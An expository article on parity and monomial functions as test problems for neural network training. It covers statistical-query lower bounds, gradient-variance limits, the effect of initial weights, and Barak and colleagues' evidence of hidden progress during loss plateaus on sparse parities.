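# Sparse parity and staircase functions as tests of whether compact algorithms are learned gradually

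## Parity functions and what they can test

A parity function maps a string of bits to a single bit that indicates whether the number of 1s at certain chosen positions is even or odd. Researchers use parity functions as test problems for neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on examples. The parity rule is very short, yet a learner that has most of it right predicts no better than chance. Parity functions therefore help test whether a learning system must acquire a short algorithm all at once. The answer bears on the claim that general reasoning has a compact core, but the question is far easier to study on functions that can be written on one line.

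### Parities and monomials

The mathematics is simplest when each bit is +1 or −1, with −1 standing for 1 and +1 for 0. For a set S of positions among the n input bits, the parity function on S is the product of the bits at those positions. The product is +1 if an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 if an odd number are, so in 0/1 notation it is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the chosen bits. For example, if n = 4 and S = {1, 3}, the function is x₁x₃, and x₂ and x₄ have no effect.

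In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) pose a learning problem in which a set S of k bit positions is chosen at random and hidden from the learner. The learner receives uniformly random n-bit strings, each labeled with the product of its bits at the positions in S, and must recover S from these examples. When k is a small fixed number and n is much larger, the target is a sparse parity.

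A product of distinct input bits is also known as a monomial, so "parity function" and "monomial" are two names for the same thing. The second name is useful because monomials are the building blocks of all other functions on bits. O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a textbook, proves that every function on n bits equals exactly one weighted sum of monomials, with at most 2ⁿ terms (the empty product, which is always 1, counts as a monomial too). No bit ever needs to appear squared, since both +1 and −1 have the square 1. The larger of two bits, for instance, is

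½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂,

and the majority vote of three bits is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The weight of a monomial in this sum is its Fourier coefficient. It measures the correlation between the monomial and the function, and equals the average of their product over all inputs. In the majority vote, x₁ matches the outcome on six of the eight inputs and differs on two, so its coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. A learner that has discovered only x₁ can therefore already predict the outcome correctly on three quarters of inputs. A parity function has a coefficient of 1 on its own monomial and 0 on every other.

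### A rule of about 14 bits

From here on, a function is compact if a few bits can describe it or a small network can compute it. Neither property determines how easily a learner will find the function.

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 ways to choose the three positions. The base-2 logarithm of 19,600 is about 14.3, so a learner that already knows the target is a product of three bits needs about 14 bits of information to identify the right three. By comparison, a full table of values for an arbitrary yes-or-no function of 50 bits has 2⁵⁰ entries, about a quadrillion. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), most formulations take k as known and leave only S to be learned.

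The network that computes the rule is also small. Barak and colleagues note that a two-layer network needs only k hidden units, the simple elements between input and output, to represent a parity of k bits. One unit is enough if its response to a weighted sum of the inputs is a sine wave. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses parity as a test task because it is "mechanistically easy but practically hard". Its task is the XOR of every bit in a string, and the known difficulty is applying the rule to strings of new lengths, but there too a simple procedure is hard to learn.

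### Training by small steps

Most of the results on parity concern one family of training procedures. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little way against the gradient:

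new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the steps cheap and somewhat noisy.

In online SGD, every batch contains new examples, so memorising old ones does not help. Gopalani and Hu (2025) point out in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that training and test loss are essentially the same in this setting, so a single curve describes both.

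A plateau is a stretch of training in which loss and accuracy hardly change. On a parity task, accuracy during the plateau is usually 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Barak and colleagues saw long plateaus followed by a rapid fall in error in almost all the network types they trained on sparse parities.

### Why a partly right guess earns nothing

Gradient descent depends on small improvements, but on a parity function a partly correct guess of the relevant indices scores no better than a wholly wrong one. In the four-bit example with S = {1, 3}, a learner that guesses {1, 2} has one index right. Multiplying its guess x₁x₂ by the target x₁x₃ gives x₂x₃, because x₁² = 1. The guess is right exactly when x₂ and x₃ are equal, which happens on 8 of the 16 inputs. The guess {2, 4}, which contains neither relevant index, also matches on 8 inputs, as does {1, 3, 4}, which contains both relevant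 indices and one extra.

Any two distinct parities are uncorrelated, or orthogonal, and O'Donnell proves this in a few lines with the same kind of argument. Multiplying the parities of two different sets S and T cancels the bits that the sets share and leaves the parity of the bits that lie in only one of them. There is at least one such bit because the sets differ. The bits are independent and each has an average of zero, so the average of their product is also zero. The correlation of two ±1 functions is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so two distinct parities agree on exactly half of the inputs.

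The proof depends on all inputs being equally likely. If each bit were independent but had an average of ½ instead of 0, the guess {1, 2} would have a correlation of ½ × ½ = ¼ with the target {1, 3}, which a learner could detect. Barak and colleagues mention several earlier works in which a favourable input distribution lets networks learn parities efficiently, but they use uniform bits to study the hard case.

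A learner that has found only k − 1 of the k relevant positions can predict the label no better than chance, whatever it computes from those bits, because the missing bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and changing it flips the label. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), which uses a hidden parity as a test target, states the result in terms of sets of known inputs. The error is 0 if the set contains every relevant input and ½ if it lacks even one.

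The monomial expansion shows what this does to the loss. Let the loss be the average squared difference between the network's output and the label, and write c(T) for the output's Fourier coefficient on the monomial of a set T. Because the monomials are orthogonal, the square expands into

loss = (1 − c(S))² + the sum of c(T)² over all sets T other than S.

A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. Putting weight on any monomial except the correct one raises the loss, and for n = 50 there are about a quadrillion monomials. The formula still allows for gradual learning, because a network's output is usually a mixture of many monomials, and the weight on the correct one, c(S), may start tiny and grow. Whether the gradient can pick out that growth depends on the network and the noise in the batches, not on orthogonality alone.

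The same property that rules out partial credit makes S easy to identify by elimination. Each wrong set predicts the wrong label on half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. With n = 50 and k = 3, the expected number of wrong sets remaining after 20 examples is 19,599 / 2²⁰, or about 0.02. A program that checks all 19,600 sets against those 20 examples will nearly always find S. In general, the number of examples needed grows only like k log n, as Barak and colleagues note. A small sample therefore contains enough information to identify S, and whatever makes parity hard for a network lies in the search for S.

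### Why researchers use so artificial a task

Parity tasks are useful as tests because the experimenter knows the correct answer in advance, including exactly which inputs matter, and can therefore measure how close the weights are to it at every step. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for example, three of 20 input bits determine the label and the other 17 are distractors. Simon, Kunin and colleagues observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that experimenters can record every weight, gradient and loss value in any network. They usually lack a simple description of the data, however, and a parity task supplies one. A precise definition also makes it possible to prove that no learner of a certain type will succeed within a certain number of steps, which failed experiments alone could not establish. These advantages have made sparse parity a standard problem,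 and *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (2025) describes it as "widely adopted for understanding neural network optimization". But parity is a narrow test. Simon and colleagues say that each of the current nonlinear toy models captures a slice of the learning dynamics and that no unified framework has emerged, so a result on parity carries over to other tasks only where there is some reason to think they share its structure.

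### What "sudden" can mean

The question of whether a network acquires a short algorithm "all at once" runs together several claims that can come apart.

Whether a training curve shows an abrupt change depends partly on the measure, such as loss or accuracy. Suppose that a network's output is 0.3 plus c times the correct label, that its prediction is the sign of the output, and that c rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. While c is below 0.3, the output is always positive and the accuracy is 50 per cent. Once c passes 0.3, the accuracy jumps to 100 per cent, but the squared loss, (1 − c)² + 0.09, falls smoothly throughout. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, discusses cases like this under the heading of apparent jumps. A smooth average loss can also conceal sharp improvements on small groups of examples, so *Hidden Breakthroughs in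 Language Model Training* (2025) follows the loss on each example separately.

The curves do not show whether a change that looks abrupt is also abrupt in the weights. Gopalani and Hu trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. They knew which input positions the network should use for each output, and they tracked the share of its attention scores that fell on those positions. Attention scores determine how much the network draws on each position. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rose notably while the loss barely moved, and the loss dropped sharply only afterwards. Steady movement towards the solution that loss and accuracy do not show is called hidden progress. In this experiment, it rules out the idea that the network stayed the same and then changed all at once.

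A stronger claim is that the target has no useful intermediate stage, meaning no simpler function that a learner could reach first and that would improve its predictions. Whether such a stage exists depends on the target, and the shape of a training curve is poor evidence for its absence. The majority vote of three bits has such a stage, since x₁ alone is right three times in four. The addition task of Gopalani and Hu also has one, because the first output is a copy of the first input, which the network learned to produce early, during the plateau. Yet the loss on that task still fell abruptly. A single parity under uniform inputs has no such stage, for the reasons given above, but this doesn't settle whether the weights approach it gradually.

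Finally, training may never find the function. The loss curve then stays flat, and for as long as the experiment lasts it looks just like the plateau before a sudden success. Telling the two apart requires a proof about what a whole class of learners can do. Statistical query learners, for example, use only noisy averages over the data, and there are severe bounds on how well they can learn parities over many bits.

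## Parity over many bits: a short rule that gradient descent cannot find

Sparse parities keep S small, but if S can be any subset of the n input positions, there are 2ⁿ candidates. n bits are enough to identify one, with a 1 for each position in S and a 0 for every other position. With n = 100, the rule is compact at 100 bits, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sets, far too many to check one by one. Ordinary linear algebra finds the right set almost instantly, but gradient descent does not find it in any feasible time unless its arithmetic is extremely precise or someone has designed the network for the purpose.

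### Solving for S with linear equations

Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. In 0/1 notation, the label is then the sum s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ in two-element arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The learner knows the x values and the label, so each example gives one linear equation in the unknowns s₁ to sₙ.

Suppose that n = 3 and the learner receives three examples:

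| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the equation for 110 to the equation for 111 cancels s₁ and s₂, since anything added to itself is 0, and leaves s₃ = 1. The equation for 011 then gives s₂ = 0, and the equation for 110 gives s₁ = 1. The hidden set is {1, 3}.

Gaussian elimination does the same for any n. It uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the other equations, then repeats with the next unknown. About 2n random examples are enough. Each one rules out a given wrong set with probability ½, so the chance that any of the fewer than 2ⁿ wrong sets is consistent with all 2n examples is below 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 100, this means 200 examples and about two million operations on single bits. The work grows roughly as the cube of n.

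### Learners that see only averages

Elimination depends on the exact content of individual examples. Many other methods use examples only through averages. Kearns introduced a model of these methods in the early 1990s, and Reyzin (2020) surveys it in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. A statistical query consists of a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) of an input and its label that takes the value +1 or −1. The reply can be any number within τ of the true average of q, even the least helpful one. A statistical query (SQ) learner gets information about the target only from these replies. It counts as efficient if the number of queries, the time to evaluate each one and 1/τ all grow no faster than a power of n. The limit on 1/τ is there because estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² random examples.

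Kearns wanted algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. If each label flips with probability η, every correlation with the label is multiplied by 1 − 2η, and a learner that knows η can divide by that factor to correct for the noise. A method based on averages can therefore work at noise levels where solving a chain of exact equations would fail.

A correlational statistical query (CSQ) learner may request only the average of h(x)y, the correlation between the label and some function h of the input. For labels of +1 and −1, the restriction costs little, because any query splits into

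q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + ½y[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)].

The part without y doesn't depend on the target, so a learner that knows the input distribution can calculate its average without a query. The part with y is a difference of two correlations. SQ and CSQ learners are therefore equally powerful when labels take two values and the input distribution is known. Zhao warns that this fails for real-valued labels, because an SQ learner can then also query quantities such as the average of y²φ(x), where φ is some function of the input.

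Both kinds of learner fail on parity because monomials are orthogonal. For any query function h with values between −1 and 1, the correlation with the parity on S is h's Fourier coefficient on that monomial. The squares of all 2ⁿ coefficients add up to the average of h², which is at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with h larger than τ in absolute value. For all the others, 0 is a valid reply. A learner that keeps receiving 0 therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² sets with each query. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets, so the learner needs more than 10²⁴ queries.

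Blum and co-authors turned this kind of argument into a general theorem in 1994. They defined the SQ dimension of a class of functions as, roughly, the largest number of its members that are pairwise almost uncorrelated. In Reyzin's statement of the result, a learner with tolerance τ needs at least (Dτ² − 1)/2 queries for a class of dimension D. The 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated under uniform inputs, so their class has dimension 2ⁿ and no efficient SQ learner. The proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about computation.

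### Why the gradient barely depends on S

The link to neural networks is that a gradient is also an average over the data. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much that average can reveal about the target. Let p(x) be the network's output, and let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes as one particular weight rises. If the loss is the average of ½(p(x) − y)², its gradient for that weight is

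average of p(x)g(x) − average of y·g(x).

The average of p(x)g(x) does not involve the labels, so it is the same for every S. All the information about the target is in the average of y·g(x), which is the Fourier coefficient of g on the monomial of S.

The squares of the Fourier coefficients of g over all 2ⁿ sets add up to the average of g². For a randomly chosen S, the expected square of the relevant coefficient is therefore the average of g² divided by 2ⁿ. Adding this up over all the weights gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove:

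variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ⁿ,

where G² bounds the average squared length of the list of all the g values. They prove it for certain classification losses as well as for squared loss. Nothing in the argument depends on the design of the network. Extra layers or units can raise G, but G would have to grow exponentially with n to make up for the 2ⁿ.

For n = 100, the part of the gradient that depends on S is typically about G/2⁵⁰, or a quadrillionth of G. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding alone can hide it. Sampling error can hide it too, because the error in an average over m examples shrinks like 1/√m. Reducing that error to one part in 2⁵⁰ would take about 2¹⁰⁰ examples, which is the number of possible inputs.

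Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show that a tiny signal at each step does not build up over a long run when the weights are slightly noisy. They compare training on the real labels with training on coin flips. With coin-flip labels, the average of y·g(x) is zero, and the weights follow a path that does not depend on S. On that path, the real gradient differs from the coin-flip gradient by only about G/2ⁿᐟ² for a typical S. If the random noise added to the weights at every step is small but still much larger than this difference, the two runs produce almost the same distribution of weights. A network trained on coin flips cannot predict parity, so a network trained on the real labels cannot either.

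Suppose n = 100, the learning rate times G is at most 1, and each weight receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one millionth. Each step then adds at most 2⁻⁵⁰ divided by twice the standard deviation, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, to the average probability of telling the two runs apart. After a million steps the total is about 0.0004, so the expected accuracy is at most about 50.04 per cent. Abbe and Sandon's own theorem for parities covers any network of polynomial size. It shows that, for large enough n, gradient descent cannot reach an accuracy of ½ + 2⁻ⁿᐟ¹⁰ if it takes fewer than 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰ steps, the noise has variance at least 2⁻ⁿᐟ¹⁰, and the learning rate and gradients stay below 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰.

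Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities. Each network had one hidden layer of 10n units, more than enough to represent any parity on n bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and by about n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing in a reasonable time. Gaussian elimination would solve the 30-bit problem from about 60 examples.

Abbe and Sandon regard the 2017 analysis as strong evidence that gradient methods fail on random parities, but not as a proof that SGD does. The variance bound applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do point to a formal proof of failure, but it covers a model in which the learner receives that average with a small arbitrary error. SGD instead works from a few actual examples, and this difference matters a great deal.

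### Wrong labels are a separate difficulty

Noise in the labels is a different problem from noise in the gradient. Gaussian elimination works poorly with wrong labels because it adds equations together, and the errors accumulate. If one label in ten is wrong, the sum of 50 equations is correct only about 50.0007 per cent of the time. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from such data, and some proposals for public-key cryptography rely on variants of the problem being hard. Reyzin reports that the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman takes time 2^O(n/log n), only slightly better than exponential.

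That belief is a conjecture about all algorithms, while the SQ bound is a theorem about one class of algorithms and holds even when every label is correct. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives a case that is hard for SQ learners but can be solved efficiently with noisy labels. If S can include only roughly the first log n × log log n positions, there are still too many parities for an efficient SQ learner, but the 2^O(n/log n) algorithm, applied to this shorter string, runs in polynomial time even when some labels are wrong. The gradient noise in Abbe and Sandon's theorem can also be exponentially small, and label noise that small would not disrupt elimination.

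### SGD on a network built to run another algorithm

A batch gradient differs from the true average because it depends on the particular examples in the batch. So far this difference has been treated as meaningless noise, but with a batch of one, it can be possible to recover the whole example from the gradient. Abbe and Sandon use this to prove that if some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from a polynomial number of examples, then SGD with one example per step can learn it too, to almost the same accuracy, on a suitable network of polynomial size. The result seems at first to contradict the failure of gradient descent, because it covers parities, which SGD can learn with an accuracy that tends to 100 per cent as n grows.

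Abbe and Sandon design the network to work as a computer while SGD trains it. Some parts carry out fixed calculations, with weights arranged so that SGD leaves them unchanged. Other parts act as memory, because the network's output at each step makes the gradient change particular weights in a controlled way. An example causes no update when the network already predicts its label correctly, which would bias the stored data. The general construction uses random bits to avoid this bias, but parities do not need them. SGD does find S in this construction, but only by running an existing learning algorithm that the designer built into the starting weights. The designer can set those weights without knowing S.

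The construction still works with errors in the weights of about 1/n² divided by the number of steps, which is far larger than the noise that defeats full gradient descent. But Abbe and Sandon also prove that single-example SGD fails on parities if the random disturbance to the starting weights and updates is large enough, or if each step may change only a small number of weights.

Most training uses batches of more than one example. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how the result depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ, where the computer rounds each gradient entry, clipped to lie between −1 and 1, to a multiple of ρ. They prove that

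- if bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can emulate any learner that works from examples;
- if bρ² exceeds a constant times a logarithm of the number of steps and weights, SGD can do no more than an SQ learner.

Their emulation recovers single examples by counting. In a batch of 100, the share of examples whose first bit is 1 is a whole number of hundredths, so rounding an estimate with an error below half a hundredth gives the exact count. The procedure chooses 0 or 1 at random in proportion to the counts, then does the same for the next bit on a new batch, counting only examples that begin with the bits chosen so far. Once exactly one example in a batch matches, the counts give its remaining bits. The resulting example has the same distribution as one drawn from the data, and Gaussian elimination requires only a stock of such examples.

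For example, with ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, emulation is possible for batches of up to 127 examples. The proof that SGD is no stronger than an SQ learner applies only when the batch size exceeds roughly a million multiplied by the constant and the logarithm. Neither theorem covers the sizes in between. By the same reasoning as for emulation with batches, full-batch gradient descent on a fixed set of m examples can emulate any learner that uses m examples if ρ is below 1/(8m).

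The SQ bound therefore does not apply to SGD as such at ordinary batch sizes. Zhao explains that a general proof of failure would be hard to obtain because SGD on the right network can run any efficient learning algorithm, so strong unconditional limits on SGD would settle major open questions about computation. This does not suggest that an ordinary network with random starting weights would discover elimination. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that such a network fails, even without added noise, whenever its initial outputs correlate too weakly with the target.

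### Nearly full parities depend on the starting weights

All the lower bounds above concern a hidden S drawn from a large collection. They don't apply to a single known function, since a learner designed for that function needs no data. However, for a network whose random starting weights treat every input position alike, renaming the positions changes nothing, so if training fails on a typical set of size k, it fails on every set of that size. When k is fixed, there are only about nᵏ sets, and gradient descent can learn the target with computation that grows as a power of n. But when both k and n − k grow with n, the number of sets outgrows every power of n and training fails.

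The full parity, the product of all n bits, escapes this argument because only one set has size n. An SQ learner can output it without a single query. Yet networks often fail to learn it in practice, and Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, set out to explain why. They prove that gradient descent with added noise, on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, learns nothing meaningful from any fixed parity above some minimal size. (A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise.)

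No such result can hold for every choice of starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of setting the initial weights between the inputs and the hidden units of a two-layer ReLU network. If each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the hidden layer is wide enough, one step of full gradient descent on only the output weights gives the correct sign on every input, with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ⁿ. A width of order n⁴ is enough, or n² if the units' outputs are capped. SGD with any batch size also succeeds, in a polynomial number of steps. The result extends to parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, though the required width grows with that number.

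If the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution instead, the same kind of training fails. For parities on at least half of the n bits, including the full parity, the accuracy stays exponentially close to 50 per cent unless the width, the number of steps or another setting is exponential in n. This theorem covers noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss, which is minus the product of the label and the output.

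When the weights start at ±1, the weighted sum that reaches each hidden unit already determines the parity of the input. Each product wᵢxᵢ is itself +1 or −1. With n = 4, the sum of these products can be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and their product is then +1, −1, +1, −1 or +1 respectively. That product equals the full parity of the input, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. The output layer only has to combine the hidden units to reproduce this alternating pattern. Gaussian weights do not space the sums this regularly.

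To test how fragile this advantage is, Abbe and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the ±1 weights. They prove that the network still learns the full parity when σ is at most a constant divided by n, and that it fails when σ is above some fixed constant. The range in between remains open. They also trained a network with three hidden layers on the full parity of 50 bits, using SGD with batches of 64. Test accuracy fell as σ rose, both with fresh examples and with a fixed training set. The network learned to some extent at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but not with more input bits. At 50 bits, setting a fraction of the ±1 weights to zero prevented learning, and so did choosing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

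The rule "multiply all the bits" is shorter than any list of bit positions. A network can learn it in a single step with one choice of random initial weights, but with another it stays at chance for longer than anyone could train it. A short description therefore guarantees neither sudden nor gradual learning.

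## Sparse parity: a flat loss curve with steady progress in the weights

For a small fixed k, the part of the gradient that depends on S shrinks as a power of n rather than exponentially, and ordinary networks can find S. Their loss and accuracy show no progress for most of training. Barak and colleagues trained a wide range of networks on such parities and found that the weights on the relevant bits moved steadily towards the solution during this plateau.

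### Fifteen kinds of network that find S

Barak and colleagues tested 15 network configurations. Six had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, which either were ReLUs or raised their weighted sum to the kth power. Eight used units with a zigzag, wavy polynomial or sine-wave response. The last, a PolyNet, multiplies together k weighted sums of the input bits.

They trained every configuration by online SGD with every combination of three values of n (10, 20 and 30), three values of k (2, 3 and 4), 11 batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions for the starting weights and three loss functions. Counting the configurations, this makes 13,365 combinations. A trial succeeded if the network classified 8,192 test strings without error within 100,000 steps, and a combination passed if at least 20 per cent of 25 trials succeeded at one or more of four learning rates. Every combination passed.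 The pass mark is lenient, since it allows four failures in five at the best learning rate, but with large enough batches, training succeeded far more often than it required.

Three other configurations needed batches of at least 16. Two were a ReLU network and a kth-power network, each with k hidden units, the minimum. The third was a small Transformer trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

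On these small tasks, the number of steps to success grew roughly like n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the network. Barak and colleagues write this as n^O(k). An SQ learner needs on the order of nᵏ queries if the noise in the replies does not shrink as n grows, so SGD comes fairly close to the limit for learners that use only averages. Training took less time when k was smaller, even though nothing in the networks or their starting weights favours rules that depend on few inputs.

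The power law did not hold on larger tasks, where the exponent rose, at least with a constant learning rate. Barak and colleagues suspect that drift in the weights is the cause. The information about S is easiest to extract by averaging many gradients at the same weights, but SGD changes the weights after every batch, which also changes the gradient. They did not confirm this explanation, and the n^O(k) rate has been observed only for small n.

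The networks with 100 or 1,000 kth-power units did not show the usual plateau. Their error fell roughly linearly from the start, and it fell faster with more units or larger batches. ReLU networks had a plateau at every batch size. Barak and colleagues leave open why the two kinds of unit differ, but both were trained on the same parity, so the plateau cannot be a property of the target alone.

### Evidence against random search

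Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that SGD wanders among possible weights until it happens on the right ones, even though this would explain a flat loss curve with a sudden drop.

One reason is the training time. The probability that random starting weights are close to a correct solution falls exponentially with n, so a blind search through weights would take exponentially long. A blind search through sets of k positions would take only about nᵏ steps, but its finishing times would be distributed differently from those of SGD. With n = 50 and k = 3, a search that tried one random set per step would succeed on its first step in about 51 of every million runs, and no later step would be more likely to succeed than the first. A search through the sets in a fixed order would also finish early in some runs, because S is random. In a million trials with SGD, Barak and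 colleagues saw none finish in far fewer steps than the median.

They also started several runs from the same weights but gave each one different random examples. These runs had similar loss curves and finishing times, while runs from different starting weights varied much more. If success depended on a lucky series of examples, runs with the same starting weights should have finished at very different times.

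If every hidden unit searched independently, ten times as many units would find S about ten times as fast. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 unit to 3 million, for k = 3 and n = 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs in each setting. The time to success instead levelled off at large widths, and extra units mainly reduced the number of runs that took exceptionally long.

The networks are very unlikely to be carrying out something like Gaussian elimination, because they can learn from very noisy labels. Networks with 100 ReLU units learned the parity of 3 bits out of 50 even when 49 per cent of the training labels were wrong, though not every noisy run reached perfect accuracy. Elimination fails at far lower noise levels, whereas a method based on averages can still work because the noise only shrinks the correlations to 0.02 times their normal size. Detecting a signal 50 times weaker takes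 about 2,500 times as many examples, and the noisy runs did take much longer.

The networks must also have changed their hidden weights in a way that depends on S, rather than leaving them almost unchanged and fitting only the output layer. Barak and colleagues show from earlier results that, when output weights are limited in size, a fixed list of features must contain on the order of nᵏ features to fit every parity of k bits. A network with 10 hidden units and 30 inputs has about 320 adjustable numbers, while there are 27,405 sets of four positions.

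### How the first gradient identifies S

A single ReLU neuron cannot compute a parity, but its first gradient can show which bits the parity depends on. Take n = 5 and S = {1, 2}, so that the label is y = x₁x₂. Let all five weights start at 1, and let the loss be the correlation loss, minus the average of the label times the output. The neuron is active when the sum of the bits is positive, which is when the majority of them are +1. The gradient for weight i is therefore

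−average of y·xᵢ·a(x), where a(x) = ½ + ½Maj(x).

Here Maj(x) is the majority vote of the five bits, and a(x) is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

For the relevant weight i = 1, the product y·x₁ is x₂, because x₁² = 1. For the irrelevant weight i = 3, y·x₃ is x₁x₂x₃. Both monomials average to zero, so the constant ½ contributes nothing, and only half of a Fourier coefficient of the majority vote remains. That coefficient belongs to a monomial with one bit fewer than the parity for the relevant weight, and one bit more for the irrelevant weight.

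The coefficient of x₂ is 6/16 = 0.375. The bit x₂ affects the vote only when the other four bits split two against two, and the vote then equals x₂. This happens in 6 of the 16 combinations of those four bits.

The coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ depends on the other two bits:

- If x₄ and x₅ differ, which happens half of the time, the first three bits decide the vote. The majority of three bits has a coefficient of −½ on their product.
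- If x₄ and x₅ are both +1, the vote is +1 unless the first three bits are all −1. That one exception in eight gives an average of +¼.
- If x₄ and x₅ are both −1, the same argument with the signs reversed also gives +¼.

The coefficient is therefore ½ × (−½) + ¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼ = −0.125.

Halving these coefficients and reversing their signs gives a gradient of −0.1875 on each of the two relevant weights and +0.0625 on each of the other three. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the relevant weights and lowers the irrelevant ones. The two gradient entries with the largest absolute values correspond to the coordinates in S.

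The parity of a partly correct set of inputs still has zero correlation with the label, but the neuron's initial output already has a small component along the parity of every pair. Its Fourier coefficient on x₁x₂ is 0.1875, and by symmetry it is the same on the other nine pairs. Because different parities are orthogonal, only the correct pair's component contributes to the output's correlation with the label, and the gradient indicates how to change the weights to increase that component.

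Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between the two kinds of coefficient a Fourier gap. A function has a gap of γ at S if its coefficient on every set made by removing one position from S is at least γ larger in absolute value than its coefficient on every set made by adding one. The majority vote of five bits has a gap of 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25 at S = {1, 2}, and a(x) has half that gap. If the error in every entry of a measured gradient is less than half the gap of a(x), the k largest entries are at exactly the positions in S.

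For the majority vote, the gap γ shrinks like 1/n^((k−1)/2). The number of examples needed to detect it grows like 1/γ², or about n^(k−1). With n = 51, the gradient on a relevant weight is about 0.056 for k = 2 and 0.0011 for k = 4. The gradient for k = 4 is 49 times smaller, so detecting the gap takes about 2,400 times as many examples.

The example also shows why details of the network can matter. Flipping all the bits reverses a majority vote but leaves any product of an even number of bits unchanged, so the vote's coefficients on those products are zero. If k = 3, the signal on the relevant weights would depend on one of these coefficients and would vanish. Adding a constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum breaks the symmetry. Without a bias, some of the configurations that Barak and colleagues tried fail for odd k.

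The exact formulas hold when all the starting weights have the same size. For weights from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, Barak and colleagues computed the gap numerically with n = 15 by averaging over all 32,768 inputs. With appreciable probability, the gap was comparable to that of the majority vote. They found similar gaps for sine-wave units. These calculations suggest that the mechanism is common, but they don't prove it for larger n.

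With small batches, noise hides this signal at first. Barak and colleagues describe each weight as following roughly a random walk, in which the choice of examples adds noise to every weight and the relevant weights also drift steadily. After t steps, the drift moves a relevant weight by an amount proportional to t, while the noise typically moves every weight by an amount proportional to √t. In the n = 51 case, a single example's contribution to the gradient varies by about 0.7. If the weights stayed near their starting values, the total drift would match the accumulated noise after about 160 examples for k = 2 and 380,000 for k = 4.

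### A plateau that can be worked out by hand

Noise is not the only source of a plateau. Barak and colleagues prove that one appears even when the gradient is exact, in a simplified PolyNet. They divide the inputs into k equal groups, with one relevant bit in each, and let the network multiply one weighted sum from each group:

output = (weighted sum of group 1) × … × (weighted sum of group k).

With the correlation loss, the exact gradient is zero on every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If every weight starts at 1 and k = 3, all three relevant weights follow the same equation:

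w′ = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t).

Here t is training time, and the weight grows without limit as t approaches 1.

To find the error, suppose each group has 100 inputs. Its weighted sum is the relevant bit times w, plus the sum of 99 irrelevant bits. If the irrelevant sum is smaller than w in absolute value, the group has the same sign as its relevant bit. If it is larger, the irrelevant bits determine the sign, which matches the relevant bit half the time. The network is certain to be right only when the irrelevant sum is smaller than w in all three groups, and otherwise it is right half the time. If the sum is smaller in each group with probability p, the error is ½(1 − p³).

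At t = ½ the relevant weights have doubled to 2. The sum of 99 bits is always odd, so its absolute value is less than 2 only if it equals 1 or −1, which happens with probability about 0.159. Cubing this gives 0.004, and the error is 49.8 per cent. The table continues the calculation.

| Training time t | Relevant weight w | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
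| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

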